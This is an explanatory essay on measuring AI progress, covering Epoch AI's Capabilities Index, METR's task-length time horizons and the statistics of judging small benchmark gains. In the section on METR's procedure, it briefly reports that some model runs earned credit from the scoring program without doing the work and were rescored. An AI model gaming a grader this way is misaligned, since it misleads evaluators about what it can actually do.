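Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to try to solve both problems. The index uses only benchmark scores to jointly estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is.

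### From a score to a capability

The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Percentages are awkward for this purpose because they stop at 0 and 100. Odds have no upper limit. A model that gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1, and one that gets 99% right has odds of 99 to 1. The logarithm of the odds has no limit in either direction, so it can rise in a straight line as capability rises. The index assumes that it does:

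ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D)

Here s is the score as a fraction, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Solving for s gives the formula that Epoch uses:

s = σ(α(C − D)) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. It is nearly flat when a benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for a model, and steepest when the two are evenly matched. If α is 1, three scores on the same benchmark translate as follows:

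| Score | Odds of a right answer | Log odds | Model's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.37 to 1 | −1 | 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | equal to the benchmark's difficulty |
| 88% | 7.3 to 1 | 2 | 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty |

The model that scored 88% is therefore 3 units more capable than the one that scored 27%. If the slope were 2 instead of 1, they would be only 1.5 units apart, because a given difference in capability produces a larger difference in score on a steeper benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two real benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the public ECI scale. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more to do so on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

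### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose an older model has taken only an old test, a newer model has taken only a new one, and a third model has taken both. Both tests have a slope of 1, and we set the old test's difficulty to 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | not taken (5% predicted) | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Newer | not taken (95% predicted) | 50% | 3 |

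The middle model's 88% on the old test gives it a capability of 2. It scored 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 1 unit above the model's capability, or 3. The newer model scored 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 3. We can now compare it with the older model and predict what each would score on the test it never took.

An error in one estimate carries over to later estimates in the same chain. If the middle model had scored 93% on the old test instead of 88%, its capability would be 2.6, and the estimates for the new test and the newer model would both rise to 3.6. A five-point error near the middle of the curve, from 50% to 55%, would have moved them by only 0.2. The best links are therefore models for which neither test is too easy or too hard.

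Real scores never fit together this neatly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Infinitely many solutions fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. The scale therefore needs a chosen zero and unit. Ho and colleagues set these by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while the public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

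Percentage comparisons between ECI values are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public scale but 46% higher on the paper's scale, where GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81.

### Current values and their uncertainty

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-6 Astra's value had earlier been 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. A shift of 3 points is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead, so comparisons between models should use values from the same version of the index.

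The values should also come from the same publisher. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds results from the company's internal benchmarks.

Epoch has also changed how it fits the index. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) announced a method that gives each model a range of plausible capabilities instead of a single best value. This lets Epoch estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. The probabilities depend on the assumptions that the logistic curve is right and that one number can describe a model,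 and they don't include uncertainty about either.

A nearly saturated benchmark adds little precision. In a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The logistic curve is 5.3 times as steep at 50% as at 95%, so the same random error in the score produces 5.3 times as much uncertainty about capability at 95%. Epoch's Bayesian model assumes that scores are less noisy near the top, which would reduce that factor to roughly 2.3.

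The log odds of a 100% score are infinite, so Epoch changes 100% to 99.9% before fitting the statistical model. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% on its own would put an AI model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for a score of 99%. The AI model's other scores reduce this effect, and Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice of cutoff still affects the results.

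### Evidence for one general factor

A single number summarizes many benchmarks well only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, which they generally do. Psychologists found the same pattern in people a century ago and called the shared component *g*, for general intelligence.

Greg Burnham at Epoch AI tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second that captures the most of what remains. Ho and colleagues report that his first two components explained most of the variation in nearly the same data they used. The first was close to the ECI. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it described a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models, with strong coding and weaker vision and mathematics.

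Ho and colleagues also compared the scores their fitted index predicts with the actual ones. The index accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 9 and 11 points. They had fitted the index to these same scores, so errors on a new benchmark would probably be larger.

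Some of the prediction errors vary by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise their models for different things.

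The general factor also looks stronger when the data cover several years of progress. Suppose every score is the sum of a general ability and a separate skill specific to that benchmark, which has a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across all models since 2023, two benchmarks will correlate at 0.94. Among models released this autumn, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, and the correlation would drop to 0.26. The index can therefore separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one very well and still be little help in choosing between two current models for a given job.

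For example, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 one of 164. Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering, 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. A software company that chose between them by the general index would have picked the model with the lower software score.

These domain scores come from Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its results in one domain. This makes the domain scores rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could become much better at hacking without any direct effect on its general ECI. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to score that domain.

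### Rating the questions instead of the models

In the ECI, a benchmark counts as difficult if models do badly on it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues instead rate what each question requires. They wrote 18 rubrics for abilities such as logical reasoning and for several kinds of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on their work, describes how GPT-4o applies such rubrics, giving each question a level from 0 to 5 on each one.

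Working out a safe drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function, for example, might rate 4 for knowledge of applied science, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. Testers then compare the ratings with a model's results. If the model usually succeeds on questions at level 3 for logical reasoning and usually fails at level 4, its logical reasoning ability is between 3 and 4. The resulting profile of abilities helps explain why a model fails at some tasks, which a single index does not do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a review by one of Zhou's co-authors, mentions systems that can handle advanced mathematics but struggle with long games such as Pokémon.

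Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to estimate how likely a model is to answer a particular question correctly. They train a separate program, called an assessor, on the ratings of questions with known results, and report that it predicts well even for tasks and benchmarks it has not seen. The ECI can't make such predictions because it treats a whole benchmark as one item. An assessor is therefore far more useful to a hospital that wants to know which of its requests a model is likely to get wrong.

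Another advantage of question-level ratings for measuring progress is that a question's level doesn't change when better models arrive. But the level depends on who wrote the rubric and which model applied it, and a question can be hard for a machine for a reason that no rubric covers. Zhou's method also needs results for individual questions, which many benchmarks don't publish. Ho and colleagues used average scores for that reason.

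### The curve determines the size of a unit

The ECI's equal steps come from the logistic curve, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. Take a model that improves from 50% to 88% on a benchmark, and a successor that reaches 99%. Three possible curves give different answers about which gain was larger:

| Assumed curve | Gain from 50% to 88% | Gain from 88% to 99% | Second gain relative to first |
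|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.99 | 2.60 | 31% larger |
| Normal (bell-curve) | 1.18 | 1.15 | about the same |
| Straight line | 38 | 11 | 71% smaller |

The index is less sensitive to the choice of curve than a single benchmark is, because a model that scores near the top of one test usually scores in the middle of another. Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% would change individual values but largely preserve the broad order of the models and the long rise in scores.

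The assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape is harder to defend. If a benchmark has only easy and very hard questions, scores will stall once models can answer the easy ones. A logistic curve has no such plateau, so the stall will appear in the fit as something else, such as slow progress by the models. If we let each benchmark have a rising curve of any shape, we can rank the models but can't measure how far apart they are.

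Epoch also chooses what to count as one benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 1.4 and its mathematics score implies 0, for a simple average of 0.7. If the coding benchmark's owner published it in two parts that each implied 1.4, the average would rise to 0.93.

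### Sparse data and a moving ruler

A full grid of 179 models and 38 benchmarks would have 6,802 scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324, or 19%, and used them to estimate 253 numbers. The average model had scores on about seven benchmarks. An exam board might have hundreds of questions answered by thousands of students, yet psychologists still find it notoriously difficult to combine tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, the same children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older.

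The gaps in the grid are also not random, because testers seldom run old models on new benchmarks and developers can choose which results to publish. Nearly all models score close to zero on a new benchmark. These scores fall on the flat part of the curve, where a wide range of difficulties would fit. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

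A larger problem is that researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If models improve mainly in one area, researchers will write more tests for that area, and the index will give it more weight. Suppose a new generation of models gains 10 points in mathematics and 2 points in everything else. If mathematics makes up a fifth of the benchmarks, the average gain is 3.6 points. If it makes up three-fifths, the average gain is 6.8 points for the same models. Many new mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks appeared around the time developers introduced reasoning models in 2024, so the acceleration the index shows that year may partly reflect the new mix of tests.

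One way to check would be to score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, since their designers could not have tailored them to its strengths. This check would be less precise for frontier models, because older benchmarks saturate first.

### Epoch's replies

In its FAQ on the index, Epoch AI accepts several of these limits: a single ECI value means nothing by itself, specialised models may score low despite being excellent in their own field, and developers can train for particular benchmarks. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far these models trail the leading closed ones. To limit cherry-picking, Epoch runs many tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad for the developer.

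Epoch makes the stronger claim that the scale is linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI. This definition of a unit is coherent, but it doesn't answer the objection about the curve, because no independent measure of impressiveness exists that could show whether the logistic curve or another one is right.

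The best outside check compares the index with time horizons, METR's estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. Six did better than the index, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, about half as many as the index had.

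The index therefore captures something that carries over to a test built differently. The check is weaker evidence that the index's units are equal. Both measures rise as newer models come out, which alone would produce a high correlation, and both rely heavily on software tasks. Epoch also looked for the 2024 acceleration in other measures and found one in time horizons and in a mathematics-only set of benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. The first two might share the distortion from new reasoning tests, so they are not fully independent evidence.

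### Which claims survive

Rankings are robust when the gap between scores is wide. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no plausible choice of curve or benchmarks would reverse their order. When the gap is 2 or 3 points, the order can depend on how many coding tests the index includes.

The long-term rise is also well supported. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grows by 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They found a steady increase without giving the statistical model any release dates or computing budgets. They suggest interpreting the units by comparing gaps between models with a familiar gap. For instance, OpenAI's o1-mini was about half as far above GPT-4 as GPT-5 was.

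Claims about exact slopes, including claims that progress has doubled in speed, are much weaker. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test their method for detecting accelerations. They could usually detect a doubling in speed within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration, the method still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag changes that deserve a closer look. The simulations also assumed that the logistic curve was correct, so they don't cover the errors that a wrong curve would add.

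The index can't show what fraction of the way to AGI a model has come, because it has no true zero and no endpoint. Its two fixed points are AI models, so no value on the scale marks human ability. A high score also doesn't show that a model can do a person's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these two models had the highest ECI scores but did not meet Epoch's standard for its own employees. The most concrete translation of ECI points so far is into working time. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain meant that a model could complete tasks roughly twice as long.

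## Measuring ability by the length of task a model can finish

METR measures models in hours of human work because most people understand an hour without explanation, unlike an ECI point. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need far less time, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. So the horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended.

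### Timing people and running models

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's procedure. The tasks come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and from a set of shorter software tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so no human has to judge whether a run succeeded.

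METR first pays professionals, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR typically had about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

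METR then gives the model a set of tools and a program that manages its steps. It adjusts this setup on a small group of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each test task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model earned credit from the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. The process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

A long task also has to be a single piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems takes a person 1,000 hours, but METR would count it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could be split among 1,000 people. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

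### Fitting the curve

METR assumes that the chance of success falls with the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and α sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same logistic curve that Epoch uses for the ECI, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures it by timing people on the tasks. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

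As an example, take an imaginary agent that makes 20 runs at each of five task lengths:

| Task length | Successes in 20 runs | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 95% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 17 | 85% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 9 | 45% | 52% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 5% | 6% |

A computer finds the values of h and α that make these successes and failures most probable. With natural logarithms, the best values are h = 65 minutes and α = 1.04. The same curve gives an 80% horizon. The log odds at 80% are 1.39, so log h − log t is 1.39/1.04, or 1.33, and t is about 17 minutes.

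If two more of the 16-hour runs succeed and nothing else changes, the new fit has h = 76 minutes and α = 0.87, and the 80% horizon drops to about 15.5 minutes. The agent did no worse at any length, but its extra successes on very long tasks flattened the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length. Ranking two models by their 80% horizons could therefore give the wrong order because of a few results on tasks that neither does reliably. One remedy is to give every model the same α, so that a model's horizons all rise or fall together. METR had tried this version, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicted unseen results better than METR's main method on 11 of their 12 measures.

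The 50% success rate can also mislead, because most of the variation is between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed is therefore less likely to help than a 50% success rate suggests.

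### The first chart and its limits

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the method on the grounds that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. The length of task models could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour for the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An exponential curve fitted this trend much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

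In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates were within the margins of error of the old ones, which is reassuring about the method. But the larger suite almost immediately had too few hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The longest tasks in the suite took about 30 hours, so the upper end of that interval was an extrapolation.

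The upper end of the interval is about 12 times the lower end, a difference of 3.6 doublings. Even with a doubling time of four months, that is more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is this wide because the suite was nearly saturated, it had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks take humans. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, the last model on the old chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

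Cotra's post also shows how quickly forecasts went out of date. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she had predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon much of the way from five hours to 24. Although that measurement had a wide interval, she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

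### The November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The measurements focus on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and some open-ended tasks that a program can't score.

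*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate of the first chart. A working week is close to 40 hours, and Cotra had given a one-in-five chance that horizons would exceed that length.

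Kinniment and colleagues also use a separate modelling method to calculate a second index, called MCI. This is useful because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each of many tasks would be slow and expensive, and some of them would fail. The "working week" therefore depends on somebody's judgment of how long the tasks would take, unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour.

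### Tasks that require judgment

Two of the open-ended tasks have received most of the attention. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

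The models are improving on the first task. METR rated the best designs of a year ago "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models reach "borderline above the bar". Because the ratings have no unit, nobody can say whether this improvement is equivalent to one doubling of the horizon or five, so it can't go on the same chart.

There are only a few of these tasks, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on work that is hard to check. Two weak results are limited evidence about judgment in general, but they show that a model can have a one-week horizon on automatically scored tasks and still fail to produce something METR's own staff would use. Evaluation design is also a large part of a METR researcher's job, so this is a more direct test of whether AI can take over AI research than another software task would be. Sayash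 Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI evaluations, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results.

METR had already warned about this gap, reporting on its time horizons page that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Follow-up work found exponential trends in other fields too, but at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google find in their own research work.

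### Errors in the human times

METR calculates time horizons from how long people take to finish each task, and it treats those times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. Random error widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but systematic error could matter much more. If METR's contractors were all faster than typical professionals, by about as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would be too short by a factor of 2.3, and a 12-hour horizon could really be 28 hours. It could be about five hours if the contractors were slower by the same amount.

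The calculation also ignores people who fail. Suppose four engineers try a task. Two finish, after two and four hours, and the other two give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. If we count the other two as needing at least eight hours each, the mean rises to at least 4.8 hours. Tasks that many people fail are therefore longer than their recorded times, and models that solve them should be credited with longer horizons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

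METR thinks its times probably err in the opposite direction, overestimating how long an expert would take. Its contractors start each task without context, while an employee doing similar work already knows the code and the people involved. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

Doubling times are much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as recorded, then t and h both grow by that factor, and log h − log t stays the same. Every horizon rises by the same factor, so the ratio between any two models' horizons doesn't change, and neither does the doubling time.

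An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel in this way. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and the available data can't rule it out. Suppose the recorded time for a 15-minute task is right, but a task recorded as 16 hours would take a typical professional 32. Going from 15 minutes to 16 hours takes six doublings, or 21.6 months at the new rate of one every 3.6 months. Going from 15 minutes to 32 hours takes seven, so the true doubling time would be 3.1 months. If the task would take a typical professional only 8 hours, the doubling time would be 4.3 months.

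The new suite is more exposed to this problem than the old one. Professionals timed most of the old tasks, while the new times are mostly estimates, and an estimate for a two-week project could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If most of the estimates for long tasks are wrong in the same direction, part of the measured trend comes from those errors.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

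Even perfectly measured human completion times may not reflect how hard a task is for a model. Reading a long log file to find one error might take a person 25 minutes, and fixing the error might take three. A language model reads the file in seconds, so the two jobs may be about equally hard for it.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty follows a straight line, rising by the same amount with each doubling of human time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that can only rise and is the same for all the models. In a second version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task and allowed for related tasks that tend to be hard for the same models. They fitted both versions to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. Both predicted modestly better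 than the straight line on all 12 measures.

The curve is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and have the same height on the original chart. A model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at every task length Nguyen and Fithian used to compare them.

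The corrections matter mainly for interpreting the past. They are largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for those models lie outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models in the data, the straight line and the two curves give nearly the same success rates. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. The method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it doesn't force the horizons into a pattern over time.

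Their result is more worrying for longer tasks. The straight line fits well between 30 minutes and about a day, but it need not hold for tasks of a week or a month. If week-long tasks turn out to be little harder for models than day-long ones, horizons will jump without much improvement in ability. If they are unusually hard, horizons will barely rise even as models keep getting better. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time with each new set of horizons, so that readers can see any flat or steep stretches.

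Such a plot can also show that human time is the wrong measure of task difficulty for AI in a field. METR found little relationship between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result from Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers can still calculate a horizon in such a field, but it does little to predict which tasks the model will complete.

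### Whether an hour is a good unit of ability

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes, an increase of 426. If ability is proportional to the horizon, Anthropic made more progress in those two and a half months than the whole field had made up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes this, even among people who were impressed by Opus 4.6.

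A logarithmic scale gives a more sensible picture. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. Opus 4.5 was 6.2 doublings ahead of it, and Opus 4.6 added another 1.3. Growth that looks explosive when plotted in minutes becomes a fairly straight line, much like the ECI's. But the choice of a logarithmic scale needs justification too, and the flat stretch shows that a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of difficulty.

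The way testers build a suite also makes exponential growth easier to find. A suite might have 20 tasks for each doubling of length from one minute to 34 hours, or 220 in all. If a model solves 100 of them, its successor 120 and the next model 140, the share solved rises by nine percentage points each time, while the horizon doubles from about 32 minutes to 64 and then 128. The same results show linear growth in the share solved and exponential growth in the horizon, and both measures are correct.

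Nguyen and Fithian's analysis supports this reading. Their second model gives each AI system an ability score that doesn't have to be converted into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore represent ability on its software tasks well even where the labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

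The best argument for measuring tasks in hours is economic. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a 12-hour job costs them about two and a half times as much as a five-hour job. The difference between 293 and 719 minutes is therefore meaningful to someone deciding which jobs to give a model, even without a theory of intelligence or of how the model works.

I would accept this only for jobs of the right length.

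 If α is 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), which gives these success rates:

| Length of the job | Horizon of 293 minutes | Horizon of 719 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 91% | 96% | 5 points |
| 2 hours | 71% | 86% | 15 points |
| 12 hours | 29% | 50% | 21 points |
| 40 hours | 11% | 23% | 12 points |

A company whose jobs all take about two hours gets 15 more successes per hundred attempts from the newer model. That is a real improvement, but far less than two and a half times as much finished work. A company with 40-hour jobs gets twice as many successes, but more than three-quarters of its attempts still fail. The value of a longer horizon depends on what work there is to do and what a failure costs, and the horizon measures neither. The hours are also based on how long a newcomer would take, so they don't convert directly into the salaries of experienced staff.

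### The acceleration of 2024

Horizons doubled about every seven months on the first chart and have doubled about every four months or less since. The change seems to have come in 2024, when the ECI also began rising faster. Because the two measures use different methods, their agreement looks like good evidence that AI progress as a whole accelerated.

The agreement is less impressive if both measures changed their test material at the same point. The ECI added many new reasoning benchmarks that year. METR runs old and new models on the same suite, but its short and long tasks come from different collections, so a model faces a new kind of material as its horizon grows. If the longer tasks suit the way developers now train models, the horizon will grow faster when models reach them. Both curves would then steepen in the same year even if general ability had kept improving at its old pace.

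A milder version of this argument is that progress did speed up, but only in some fields. Epoch AI found the acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, so both suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct results. Developers have also deliberately targeted these two fields. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

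WeirdML V2 is the measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, but progress could still have accelerated elsewhere, because WeirdML V2 tests models without external tools and recent training has not focused on that. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change in pace with any confidence.

The robustness of the doubling time doesn't help either, because ErnestScribbler varied the human times but kept the same tasks. A better test would run models from before and after 2024 on work that people have to grade and that developers had little reason to train for. METR's judgment tasks fit this description, but there are few of them, and the comparison so far goes back only about a year. Extending it may be difficult because some older models are no longer publicly available.

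## Deciding whether a small gain is real

Capability indexes and time horizons have risen so much over several years that the upward trend is clear, but most claims of progress concern much smaller gains. For example, a developer may announce that its new model scores 62% on a benchmark where the old one scored 60%. The old model might still have scored higher on a different set of questions, and statistics can help a reader judge how likely that is. Even a real gain may not bring AGI any closer, and statistics are not much help in judging whether it does.

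### Error bars on a two-point gain

If the benchmark has 300 questions, the old model got 180 right and the new one 186. The benchmark's designers could have written 300 other questions on the same subject, and both scores would then have come out slightly different. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that gets a share s of n questions right, it is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

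which is about 2.8 points for each model. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 4.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly −6 to +10 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least 2 points in about six out of ten such tests.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out these methods for language models. It treats the questions on a test as a sample from a much larger unseen pool, which makes sense for anyone interested in the underlying skill. Someone who only needs these 300 questions answered can ignore the uncertainty that comes from sampling the questions, though the model's answers will still vary from run to run.

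The number of questions each model needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

Here δ is the gain to be detected, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ (80% power). If the models score 60% and 62%, V is about 0.476, so detecting the gain takes about 9,300 questions per model.

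With 300 questions, the chance of detecting a true two-point gain is about 8%. An observed gain has to reach nearly 8 points to be statistically significant, so a developer who publishes only significant gains from tests of this size will greatly exaggerate the true improvement.

### Comparing the models question by question

The figure of 9,300 applies when the models answer different questions, or when a reader has only their total scores. If both models answer the same 300 questions, the results might look like this:

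| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 162 | 18 |
| Old model wrong | 24 | 96 |

The models' results have a correlation of about 0.7, because mostly the same questions are easy or hard for both. They do equally well on 258 questions, so the comparison depends on the other 42, where the new model does better on 24 and worse on 18. A fair coin tossed 42 times would give a split at least that uneven about 44% of the time.

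The evidence for a gain is still weak, but the standard error has fallen from 4.0 points to 2.2. The correlation reduces V to about 0.143, so about 2,800 questions are enough instead of 9,300. This reduction requires no extra testing, but the developer needs to publish results for each question, or at least the correlation. Miller recommends reporting the correlation along with the paired difference and its standard error.

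Miller also suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, but this figure comes from an example with a three-point gain and scores that don't vary randomly from run to run. The example also contains an arithmetic error. Two variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 give a paired variance of 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9. Correcting this lowers the required number of questions from 969 to about 730. Detecting a two-point gain on questions marked right or wrong would require far more than 1,000.

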